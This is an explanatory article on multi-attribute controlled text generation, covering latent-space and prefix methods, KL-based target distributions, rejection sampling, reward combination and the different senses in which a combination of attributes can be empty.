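# Steering language models toward several attributes at once: attribute distributions, latent spaces and empty intersections

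## Attributes, language models and latent vectors

Controlled text generation is a branch of natural language processing that tries to make a language model write text with chosen properties, such as a formal tone or a particular subject. Early methods mostly handled one property at a time, and by 2021 they did so fairly well. Controlling several properties in the same text proved harder. One line of research explains the difficulty by treating the texts that have a given property as a region of some space, so that a text with every wanted property has to lie where the regions overlap.

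### The task

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It treats a text x as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and builds up the probability of the whole one token at a time:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's prediction, appends it and repeats. The formula has no variable for sentiment or topic. After the opening "The movie", the text can continue with praise or complaint. The probability of each depends on the training data, and control means changing those probabilities.

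An attribute is a property that a text can have, such as "positive" or "about sport". An aspect is a family of attributes that exclude one another. Sentiment is an aspect with the attributes positive and negative, and topic is an aspect whose attributes might include sport and business. The exclusion is partly a convenience, since a report on a football club's debts is about both sport and business, but a dataset files it under only one of them. An attribute combination is a set of attributes, one from each of several aspects, that the same text must have. A typical combination is positive, about sport and non-toxic, which a cheerful match report with no abuse would satisfy.

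*MacLaSa* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2023) defines the task formally. There are N aspects A₁, …, A_N, each with a finite list of attributes. The user picks one attribute aₙ* from each aspect Aₙ, and the system has to produce a sentence that has all of a₁*, …, a_N* simultaneously. In the example, a civil, positive text about cooking and a civil, gloomy text about football both fail because each has only two of the three required attributes.

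### Why combinations are hard

Texts labelled for every aspect would be the obvious training data, but they rarely exist. Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, point out that labelled examples of each combination are difficult to obtain, and the number of combinations multiplies with each added aspect, so that ten aspects with four attributes each give more than a million. Researchers instead use datasets in which each text is labelled for only one aspect, such as film reviews labelled for sentiment and news articles labelled for topic. Ding and colleagues conclude that training a multi-aspect model directly on such a corpus is infeasible.

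A text can have an attribute that it isn't labeled with. A warm review of a boxing film is positive and, arguably, about sport, but it is labeled only "positive" in the data. So the corpus may well contain examples of the combination, but the training procedure has no way to identify them.

The datasets also differ in more than the attribute they label. If every positive example is a film review, a model can learn the vocabulary of film reviews along with the positivity. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) found that a model they had trained on film reviews controlled the sentiment of reviews well but tended to turn openings on other subjects into film reviews. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) give a similar example from their own system in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*. When the system was set to produce negative, non-toxic text about science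 and technology, it produced a complaint about a disappointing film.

Some combinations of attributes are scarce in ordinary writing. Gu and colleagues note that world and business news is often about war, famine or inflation, which leaves few examples with positive sentiment to learn from.

The problem persists in larger models than those on which researchers first studied it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *C3TG*, still describe existing methods as mostly switching a single attribute and lacking any way to coordinate attributes that conflict. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, prompted models of 11 to 14 billion parameters to write at five levels of a quality such as humour, then measured how well the requested order of levels matched the order that a judge model found. In stories by Llama 3.2-11B, the correlation for humour fell from 0.81 to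 0.36 when the prompt also specified a level of persuasiveness. For Qwen3-14B, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the model, and these are mid-sized models, well below the strongest systems of 2026. Asking for a specific level of a quality is also stricter than asking only that the quality be present.

### Encoders, prefixes and classifiers

Much of the research represents texts as vectors. An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, the latent vector, and a decoder is a network that turns the vector back into text. Researchers train the two together by passing a text through both and penalising the decoder for giving the original a low probability. Gu and colleagues use BERT-base, a network that processes a whole text at once, as the encoder, and average its outputs into 768 numbers per text. The latent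 space is the set of all possible vectors. Distances and averages are easy to compute there, whereas sentences can't be averaged directly. The vectors of texts that share an attribute form a cloud of points, which serves as an estimate of the attribute's distribution. Gu and colleagues prefer imperfect reconstruction because they want the vector to preserve a text's attributes more than its exact wording.

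A variational autoencoder, or VAE, is an encoder and decoder pair with an extra condition on the latent space. For each text x the encoder gives a small probability distribution q(z | x) over vectors z instead of a single point, and the decoder has to recover the text from a vector drawn at random from it. Training minimises

−E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where the expectation E is over vectors drawn from q(z | x). The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it pulls the encoder's output towards a standard Gaussian p(z), a bell curve in many dimensions. The pull is there to keep the space smooth, so that a vector between two training texts also decodes into something readable. VAEs are awkward to train on text. The divergence can shrink to almost nothing, and the vectors then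 carry little information about the texts. Ding and colleagues, whose latent vectors have 128 numbers, raise and lower the weight of the second term in cycles to prevent this.

A prefix is a set of learned vectors placed before a language model's input to steer the model without changing its weights. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, every layer stores two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value, and uses them to compute later tokens. A prefix supplies additional keys and values, as if there were extra tokens before the input. Gu and colleagues use a prefix 20 tokens long. With 24 layers, two vectors per layer and 1,024 numbers per vector, the prefix contains about 983,000 numbers, while the model it steers has 345 million parameters. A prefix can also connect a latent space to an ordinary language model. A small network converts the latent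 vector into a prefix, and the language model serves as the decoder.

An attribute classifier estimates the probability p(a | x) that a text x has attribute a. It can be very simple. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) steers sentiment with a classifier that is a single layer on top of the language model and has about 100,000 times fewer parameters than the model. Other classifiers take the latent vector as input, so they need little compute to train once the encoder is fixed. Classifiers are used both to steer text and to score the result, and they make mistakes in both roles. Dathathri and colleagues found that following a classifier's signal alone soon produces unnatural text that the classifier still scores highly, so they added terms that keep the output close to what the unmodified model would write.

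### The shared test bed

Most of the methods share three public datasets, one for each aspect.

| Aspect | Attributes | Dataset | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | positive, negative | IMDb | film reviews |
| Topic | world, sports, business, science and technology | AGNews | news articles |
| Toxicity | toxic, non-toxic | Jigsaw | online comments |

Each of the eight combinations includes one of two sentiments, one of four topics and non-toxicity. Gu and colleagues drew 10,000 sentences from each dataset and divided them equally among its attributes, giving 5,000 for "positive" and 2,500 for "sports". For testing, they took 35 short openings from Dathathri and colleagues, such as "In summary" and "The potato". They generated five continuations for every opening and combination, or 1,400 texts per method. None of the openings is meant to provoke abuse, so non-toxicity is the easy part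 of the test and a high score on it is weak evidence of control.

The usual decoder is GPT-2 medium, the 345-million-parameter version of OpenAI's 2019 model. Results on it are now dated, but the task is still in use. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, reran older systems under common conditions on the eight pairs of sentiment and topic. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) moved sentiment-plus-topic control to Llama and Mistral models, using small sets of add-on weights. Fine-tuning greatly improved control on the Llama models but sometimes made it worse on Mistral.

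The test varies between papers. Ding and colleagues, for example, leave out toxicity, train on 20,000 sentences per attribute and use 15 openings with 50 continuations each. Percentages from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, and they may also measure different things.

### Earlier routes to several attributes

Five older methods recur as baselines, the systems against which newer ones measure themselves. They follow three routes.

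Weighted decoding biases the choice of each token as the model writes. Before each token, PPLM (Dathathri and colleagues) computes which change in the language model's activations would raise an attribute classifier's score, moves the activations a few small steps in that direction and then draws the token. GeDi (Krause and colleagues) conditions a smaller language model once on the wanted attribute and once on its opposite, and favours tokens that are more likely under the wanted attribute. It runs more than 30 times faster than PPLM. To control several aspects, both methods can add up the influence of several classifiers.

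Multi-objective optimisation adjusts the whole text until it meets all the constraints. MUCOCO, from Kumar and colleagues, represents each position in the sentence as a mixture of possible tokens and improves the mixtures by gradient descent, raising the penalty on a constraint for as long as the text violates it. Mix&Match, introduced in *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022), adds the scores of separate models into one total called energy. It then masks a random token, uses BERT to generate a replacement, and accepts or rejects the new text with a probability that favours lower energy. This is slow. Ding and colleagues measured about 165 seconds per sentence for Mix&Match and 41 for PPLM, while prefix methods need under a second.

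Prefix-tuning trains a prefix for each attribute and combines the prefixes when generating text. The baseline here is Contrastive Prefix, which Qian, Dong and colleagues introduced in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*. It trains the prefixes together so that each also reflects its relation to the others, such as the opposition between positive and negative. The simplest way to combine aspects is to place one prefix after another. *LiFi* (2024) describes prefix methods as needing far fewer parameters and much less time than the alternatives, but giving weaker control.

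Some of these baselines are poorly suited to the test, which partly explains newer methods' lead over them. Kumar and colleagues tested MUCOCO on translation and on rewriting existing sentences, and its output became garbled when Gu and colleagues used it to write from scratch. Mix&Match cannot produce long sentences from scratch, so Gu and colleagues gave it PPLM's output to revise. They also had to reimplement Contrastive Prefix because its code was not public.

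Even so, the baselines' scores drop in a way that poor fit does not explain. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, a prefix for business alone scored 93.5% on topic. When they combined business with negative and non-toxic in Contrastive Prefix, the topic score was 79.2%, and with positive and non-toxic it was 41.7%. Only the requested sentiment differed between the two combinations. Gu and colleagues put such losses down to interference between separately trained controllers. In their account, each controller pulls the text towards the centre of its own attribute's distribution, and a compromise between the centres can fall where few texts have all the attributes.

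## Control as a change in the model's distribution over texts

Instead of combining separately trained controllers, one can start by specifying what the model's output as a whole should look like. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, treat control as a change to the model's probability distribution over complete texts. They first work out the best distribution with the wanted properties, and then train a model to imitate it. The first step has an exact solution in theory, and most of the practical difficulty is in training the model.

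### Constraints and the closest distribution

Let a(x) be the probability that the original language model gives to the text x. A feature φᵢ(x) assigns a number to every text, for instance 1 if a classifier labels the text as sport and 0 if not. The user sets a target for the average of each feature over the model's output. A target of 1 for the sport feature means every text should be about sport, and a target of 0.5 for a feature that detects female characters means half of the texts should mention one.

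Khalifa and colleagues call the sport requirement a pointwise constraint, because each text either meets it or doesn't. The requirement about female characters is a distributional constraint. It applies to the collection as a whole, so a reward that scores texts one at a time can't express it. Combinations of attributes, such as positive, about sport and non-toxic, are pointwise.

Many distributions meet the same constraints. A model that repeats one cheerful sentence about football forever is perfectly positive and perfectly about sport. To rule out such solutions, Khalifa and colleagues also ask for the smallest possible change to the original model, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

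D(c ‖ a) = Σₓ c(x) · ln( c(x) / a(x) )

D(c ‖ a) is the average, over texts drawn from c, of the logarithm of the ratio of each text's probability under c to its probability under a. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and infinite if c can produce a text that a can't. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. D(c ‖ a) usually differs from D(a ‖ c).

Let C be the set of all distributions that meet the constraints. The target p is the member of C with the smallest D(p ‖ a). Theorem 1 of the paper, which reformulates results from information geometry, describes this target for a finite set of texts, on the assumption that C is not empty. It has three parts:

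- There is exactly one such p, and p(x) = (1/Z) · a(x) · 1[x ∈ X_C] · exp(Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x)). The bracketed term is 1 if at least one distribution in C gives x a positive probability, and 0 otherwise. The λᵢ are real numbers, one per feature, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.
- The same formula without the bracketed term can approximate p as closely as desired, given suitable values of λᵢ.
- For every c in C, D(c ‖ a) = D(c ‖ p) + D(p ‖ a). Any other way of meeting the constraints costs as much as p does, plus its own distance from p.

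The product in the first part, before division by Z, is an energy-based model, which defines a distribution through a score called the energy. Lower energy means higher probability.

Khalifa and colleagues applied a single distributional constraint to a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. The model wrote about women 7.4% of the time, and they wanted 50%. The exponential formula multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by e^λ and then rescales. For an even split, 0.074 · e^λ must equal 0.926, so e^λ is about 12.5 and λ about 2.5. Within each group, the biographies keep their relative probabilities. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.65 nats, compared with 2.6 if every biography were about a woman.

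The theorem holds only if C is not empty. If a user asks for 60% positive and 60% negative texts, and no text can be both, then no distribution qualifies. None qualifies either if the user wants every text to have two attributes that never occur together. In such cases the theorem provides no target, not even a nearest compromise. The next section describes the different senses in which an intersection can be empty.

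### What a combination costs

When all constraints are pointwise, the formula becomes much simpler. Let b(x) be 1 if x has every wanted attribute and 0 otherwise. If b(x) = 1, a distribution that always returns x meets the constraints, so x belongs to X_C. If b(x) = 0, no distribution in C can ever produce x. The bracketed term is therefore just b(x). Every φᵢ equals 1 on the remaining texts, so the exponential is the same constant for all of them and disappears into Z. This leaves

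p(x) = a(x) · b(x) / Z, or p(x) ∝ a(x)b(x)

The target distribution is the original model's distribution conditioned on the text having all the desired attributes. It gives zero probability to any text that lacks one of them and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

Z is now the probability that an ordinary output already has the combination of attributes. For every text that has it, p(x)/a(x) is 1/Z, so the KL divergence is −ln Z.

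Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs are about sport, 20% are positive and 0.5% are both. If the target distribution is the model's own distribution restricted to texts with both attributes, its KL divergence from the original is −ln 0.005, about 5.3 nats. The simplest way to sample from the target is rejection sampling, which draws texts from the original model until one has both attributes. This takes 1/0.005 = 200 draws on average. The expected number of draws is e raised to the KL divergence, so each additional nat multiplies it by about 2.7. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, use the same relation for the choice of a single token.

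The KL divergence from the original model can also be split between the attributes. Requiring sport alone contributes 3.0 nats. Only a tenth of the sport texts are positive, so requiring positivity as well adds another 2.3. In the opposite order, positivity contributes 1.6 and sport then adds 3.7, for the same total of 5.3. Khalifa and colleagues prove more generally that imposing constraints in stages leads to the same target distribution as imposing them together. If sport and positivity were independent, 1% of texts would have both and the total would be 4.6 nats. The actual total is 0.7 nats higher because the two occur together only half as often.

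### Training a model to reach the target

The formula gives the relative probability of any two finished texts, but not a way to generate one. Computing the right probability for each next token would require summing over all possible endings.

Khalifa and colleagues handle this in two steps. For distributional constraints, they first find the weights λᵢ. They draw a large batch of texts from the original model, weight each text by exp(Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x)), and adjust the λᵢ by gradient descent until the weighted averages of the features φᵢ match the targets. Pointwise constraints don't need this step.

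The method then trains a copy of the model, π, to minimise D(p ‖ π). Because nobody can sample from p yet, it draws training texts from a distribution q that can be sampled, and multiplies each text's effect on training by an importance weight, a(x)b(x)/q(x) in the pointwise case. Texts that lack an attribute get a weight of zero and have no effect on training. If q is the original model and the combination of attributes has a probability of 0.5%, about 199 of every 200 samples are wasted. The algorithm, KL-adaptive distributional policy gradient, therefore checks periodically whether π is closer to p than q is, and if so uses π as the new q. This produces more useful samples, which improve π further. In a test with the words "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", the adaptive version's speed advantage grew as the required word became rarer.

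The pointwise experiments covered 17 constraints on GPT-2, including single words, word lists and sentiment. The distributional method came closer to the target p than all three reinforcement learning baselines and produced more varied text. One baseline, which maximised a reward while penalising distance from the original model, wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" 4,418 times in 10,000 samples under the constraint "very positive". In a separate comparison on 500 continuations of short openings, the distributional method produced the requested sentiment 56% of the time for positive and 51% for negative, against 52% and 14% for PPLM. CTRL, a model about 14 times larger, reached 78% and 44% with more conservative sampling settings.

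So barely half of the outputs had even a single requested sentiment. To test whether the training algorithm was the cause, Khalifa and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning on perfect examples. They drew a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing". When the fine-tuned model was predicting unseen examples best, only 56% of its outputs contained the word. Further training raised the share, but by then the model was memorising its examples.

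The distributional experiment on biographies raised the share of women from 7.4% to about 36%, short of the 50% target. Khalifa and colleagues also combined that target with a pointwise constraint on profession:

| Required profession | Share before | Share after | Women after (target 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
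| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The rarer a profession was initially, the further the trained model fell short of the constraint. Results from four professions are only suggestive, but this pattern is what we would expect from the KL divergence.

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) also matches average features, but on a much larger scale. The features are the internal activations of a frozen copy of the model, and the targets come from real training texts instead of a user's wishes. This guarantees that a solution exists, because the distribution that produced the training texts meets the constraints. With a KL penalty, the best distribution is again the original model times an exponential of the features, although the experiments omit the penalty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 54.8% of programming problems at the first attempt,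 compared with 48.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 53.5% for reinforcement learning with a correctness check. Reinforcement learning also made the model much worse at predicting real code, raising its loss from 0.338 to 0.774, while feature matching lowered the loss to 0.207. The results extend to models of 7 billion parameters, but they concern code and translation, and the experiments did not include requests for combinations of attributes.

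### Guaranteeing the constraint

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, explain that training alone cannot rule out forbidden texts, because fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero. They also prove a more general limit, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. In one example, a model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a filter accepts only correct solutions, so the filtered distribution contains only solvable puzzles. To reproduce that distribution exactly, token by token, a model would have to avoid unsolvable puzzles before writing any solution. It would therefore need a fast way to determine whether a solution exists, and for some kinds of puzzle there is none. So in some cases no practical language model can match the target a(x)b(x)/Z, even though it is easy to define.

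Their method, GUARD, accepts this and combines training with rejection. It trains a model π to approximate p, then draws from π until a text passes the filter. Let p′ be the distribution of the texts that pass. Kim and colleagues prove that

D(p ‖ π) = D(p ‖ p′) − ln(acceptance rate)

Both terms on the right are nonnegative, so training that reduces the left side limits the distortion of the output and the number of wasted draws.

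One of their experiments has almost the same numbers as the sport example. A version of GPT-2 had to continue a story with a negative opening so that its last sentence was highly positive. The original model succeeded in 0.5% of attempts and the trained model in 30.6%, so the average number of draws needed for one success fell from 200 to about three. In another experiment, Gemma-2B had to include the word "amazing" in a short text, and training raised the acceptance rate from 0.23% to 41.6%.

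Kim and colleagues also tried asking for the constraint in the prompt. With Gemma-2B this raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the texts became more alike and "amazing" tended to appear near the beginning. Prompting still helped to start training, because it supplied successful examples early on. The guarantee is only as good as the filter, so a classifier's mistakes carry over to the output. The method also assumes that the trained model can produce at least one acceptable text, since otherwise the loop never ends.

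Other work enforces constraints while the text is being written, usually by token masking, which removes every next token that would immediately break the rule. Masking does not produce the target distribution either. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule that no word may exceed five characters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then has no good way to continue. They therefore develop several drafts in parallel and favour those that still have probable continuations. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, record invalid openings and never draw them again, which reduces waste while still sampling exactly from the target. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, seek an efficient method that preserves the distribution for rules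 that a finite automaton can check.

These techniques are most useful when a program can reject an unfinished text, as it can with computer code or a database query. They are much less useful for sentiment and topic, because a checker can rule out very little before the text is complete. For example, a match report that begins gloomily can still have a happy ending.

### Multiplying classifier scores

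A filter needs a yes or a no, but most classifiers return a score between 0 and 1. Many methods use the scores directly. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, define a distribution proportional to exp(Σᵢ λᵢfᵢ(x)), where each fᵢ measures how well the text meets one constraint and λᵢ is its weight. If one function is the log-probability under the language model and the others are logarithms of classifier scores s₁ and s₂, this becomes a product:

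p(x) ∝ a(x) · s₁(x)^λ₁ · s₂(x)^λ₂

Mix&Match adds up its energies on the same principle. A hard constraint is the extreme case, where a violation adds a very large penalty.

The product behaves differently from the filter when no text has both attributes. Take a model that can produce only three texts, with all weights equal to 1:

| Text | Base probability | Sport score | Positive score | Product | After rescaling |
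|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0405 | 0.476 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0405 | 0.476 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0040 | 0.047 |

A is clearly about sport and clearly not positive, B is the reverse, and C is neither. A filter that required both scores to exceed 0.5 would delete all three texts and leave no distribution. The product returns A or B about 95% of the time. Its KL divergence from the base probabilities is only 0.02 nats, so it has hardly changed the model. Greater weights don't help, since squaring both scores reduces C's share to about 2% but leaves A and B tied.

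The sum of the products before rescaling isn't enough to estimate whether a combination of attributes is feasible, because a low sum doesn't distinguish a rare combination from a missing one. Here the sum is 0.085, which is 17 times the Z of 0.005 in the earlier example, where texts with both attributes did exist.

The product is correct if a score of 0.1 means that one reader in ten would call the text positive, and if readers judge the two attributes independently for a given text. It then gives the exact distribution of texts that a randomly chosen reader would label with both attributes. Someone who wants a text that most readers would call both positive and about sport needs a different distribution.

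Sampling from the product introduces its own errors, so poor results from an energy-based method can come from the sampler as well as from the target. COLD replaces tokens with continuous vectors so that it can follow the gradient of the energy while adding random noise, then converts the result back to text. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) shows that COLD and two similar samplers do not converge to the distributions they are meant to sample. The formula assigns energies to vectors that correspond to no text, and these vectors distort the result. The paper's own samplers, which are designed to converge correctly, generally produced more fluent text and followed the constraints better.

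### Rewards with a KL penalty

The standard way to adjust large language models after their initial training also leads to a distribution of this form. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x)] − β · D(π ‖ a)

where r is the reward, the average E is over texts from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π is

π*(x) = (1/Z) · a(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

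*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of the following proof. Solving this equation for r(x) and substituting the result into the objective gives β ln Z − β · D(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the form is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic correctness check.

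With several rewards, r(x) becomes a weighted sum Σᵢ λᵢrᵢ(x), and the exponential becomes a product with one factor per reward. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which is about diffusion models, starts from models each trained on one reward. For each reward, exp(rᵢ(x)/β) is proportional to the ratio of the trained model's distribution to the original model's, so these ratios can replace the rewards.

The sport example shows what a sum of rewards does to a combination. Give each text one point for being about sport and one for being positive. The original model has both attributes in 0.5% of texts, exactly one in 24%, and neither in 75.5%. The ideal result of training depends on β:

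| β | Both attributes | Exactly one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 45.2% | 52.3% |
| 0.5 | 9.7% | 63.3% | 27.0% |
| 0.2 | 75.2% | 24.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

At β = 0.5 the average reward has risen from 0.25 to 0.83, but fewer than one text in ten has both attributes. Lowering β weakens the penalty and raises that share, but only because some texts do have both. If none did, lowering β would fill the output with texts that have exactly one attribute, much as the product of scores did.

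A reward of 1 for the whole combination and 0 for anything else avoids that outcome. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) prove that as β approaches zero, the ideal distribution for such a reward becomes the filtered target a(x)b(x)/Z. But in practice, models trained with weak penalties often lose variety. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence, since reinforcement learning minimises D(π ‖ p) while Khalifa's method minimises D(p ‖ π).

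Suppose the target consists of ten equally likely texts. A model that always writes the same one has a D(π ‖ p) of 2.3 nats, but its D(p ‖ π) is infinite because it misses the other nine. A second model covers all ten equally but puts a tenth of its probability on texts outside the target. Its D(p ‖ π) is only 0.1 nats, but its D(π ‖ p) is infinite. Reinforcement learning, which minimizes D(π ‖ p), therefore penalizes texts outside the target more than repetition, while the distributional method penalizes repetition more because it minimizes D(p ‖ π).

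Kruszewski and colleagues train with a family of divergences between these two extremes, controlled by a number α. They tested this method on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks them. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, made the model much more likely to find a proof at the first attempt, but the original model caught up when both had 16 attempts. On one problem, the GRPO-trained model produced 16 identical proofs. Training with α = 0.25 solved the most problems within 256 attempts, and values of α close to 1 matched reinforcement learning at the first attempt. These results come from one task and one base model.

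*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the loss of variety to the limit that Kim and colleagues proved. As β falls, the ideal distribution moves towards the filtered target, which the model may be unable to represent. The model can represent a distribution that earns the full reward by repeating a few acceptable texts, so training drifts towards that instead. If the argument is right, a weaker penalty is a risky way to pursue a rare combination, even though it looks like the right choice from the table above.

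### Several objectives at decoding time

Reward models can also guide a language model as it generates text, without training it. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) generates several candidate continuations, scores them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and chooses among them by pairwise comparison. The user can change the objectives or their weights between requests. Before combining the scores, the method puts them on a common scale within each batch of candidates. Reward models have no natural unit, so the effect of a given weight would otherwise depend on each model's arbitrary scale. The method scored 0.797 on a harmonic measure of balance between the objectives, compared with 0.750 for the strongest of the other methods.

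A harmonic mean suits this purpose because one low score pulls it down. Texts A and C from the earlier example have ordinary averages of 0.5 and 0.2, but their harmonic means are 0.18 and 0.20, so the lopsided text A now ranks below C.

Improving one objective does not necessarily improve the others. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), guidance at decoding time consistently raised the selected objective and left the others close to their original levels. Side effects were therefore small, but the objectives did not all improve together.

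Choosing among candidates also does not reduce the KL divergence required to get the wanted combination of attributes. If 0.5% of complete texts have that combination, 16 independent drafts will include at least one such text only about 8% of the time. Selecting at intermediate points can improve the odds if promising beginnings score higher than others.

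## What it means for an intersection of attributes to be empty

Sampling more drafts helps only if some draft could have the wanted combination of attributes. When a combination keeps failing, there may be no text that has it, or such texts may exist and the problem may be in the model, the training data, the encoder or the decoder. The output can look much the same in both cases, but the possible repairs differ.

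### Five ways for a combination to fail

| Case | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Any text with both attributes | Under 20 words long and over 100 words long |
| Improbable | Probability under the model | A match report without the letter "e" |
| Unobserved | Training examples | Cheerful business news, when the data contain only cheerful film reviews and gloomy business news |
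| Separated | A region of latent space where the attribute clouds meet | Cheerful business news whose vectors lie far from the film reviews that define "positive" |
| Lost in decoding | An attribute in the finished text | A vector near both "negative" and "world" that decodes into a film review |

An intersection is strictly empty, containing no text, only when the combination of attributes is impossible. Improbable, unobserved and separated combinations are effectively empty because the texts exist, but a particular method has too little probability or data to reach them. A decoding failure can happen even when the intersection is not empty in either sense. A combination can have several of these problems at once.

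*ConInstruct* (2025) tests whether language models detect and resolve conflicting constraints in their instructions. A conflict between two length limits is easy to prove. Impossible combinations of ordinary attributes, such as sentiment and topic, are hard to find because nobody can prove in the same way that no text has both. For example, a report on a famine could be cheerful if it described the arrival of food.

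The match report without an "e" can exist ("A good win. Our back row ran hard all day."). About one letter in eight in English is an "e", so if letters were independent, a 200-letter report would lack it about once in 400 billion attempts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes ordinary sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and this one is even lower. Sampling also can't distinguish an improbable combination from an impossible one. If all 175 texts that the shared test bed produces for a combination fail, we can rule out only success rates above about 1.7%, with 95% confidence.

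Statisticians who generate artificial populations from surveys distinguish combinations of attributes that are impossible from those that exist but that the survey missed. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) calls the first kind structural zeros and the second sampling zeros. A five-year-old with a driving licence would be a structural zero. Sampling zeros can be numerous. In *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025), the sample contained 30,820 of the population's 264,005 distinct combinations, or 11.67%. The missing combinations were individually rare, but together they described about 44% of the population.

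That count was possible because the researchers had the population to compare with. *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes* (2026) likewise scores a generator on how many valid combinations missing from its training sample it recovers. Nobody has a complete population of texts, so this check can't be done for language. More data doesn't remove the problem. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that many plausible pairings of an attribute with an object are rare or absent even in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images.

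Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues (2026) show in *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* that when a combination of attributes is missing from the data, the data alone cannot determine what it looks like. One has to assume something about how it relates to the combinations that are present. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) gives assumptions under which a generative model can produce unseen combinations. In its simplest example, the training data have averages at (0, 0), (a, 0) and (0, a), and the model must generate data around (a, a). Under the same assumptions, with d factors, a model trained on a number of environments proportional to d can generate data for on the order of 2ᵈ new ones.

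In the business example, the three known points could be gloomy film reviews, cheerful film reviews and gloomy business news, and the fourth would be cheerful business news. The extrapolation works if cheerfulness changes a business story the same way it changes a film review. The vocabulary probably doesn't change the same way, since reviewers praise the acting and business reporters praise the profits.

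Separation in latent space depends on the encoder, which can put film reviews and news articles far apart simply because they use different words. The "positive" cloud then contains only film reviews, and a positive business story gets a vector among the news articles, far from that cloud. To counter this, Gu and colleagues add a training term that pulls the averages of the datasets together.

*A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2022) starts from the hypothesis that possible but unseen combinations lie closer to the data than impossible ones do, but it acknowledges exceptions, including impossible combinations that lie closer to the data than possible ones. Distance in latent space therefore can't reliably show whether an unseen combination is possible.

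Decoding failures happen after the method has found a vector. Gu and colleagues' system wrote a film review when the request was for negative world news, as it also did for science and technology. The review written for world news mentions Robert Kennedy and George Bush, so some trace of the topic survived. In work on images, Demirel and colleagues separate outputs that look real but lack a requested attribute from outputs that have the attributes but look unreal. The film review is the first kind. The text alone doesn't prove that the decoder was at fault, because the vector itself may have been poor.

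### Why the mathematics rarely gives a zero

A language model computes a score sᵢ for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(token i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability at every step, and so does every finite text. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, point out that even token sequences that can never occur in training data have positive probability. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer always encodes "the" as one token, but the model also gives some probability to "th" followed by "e".

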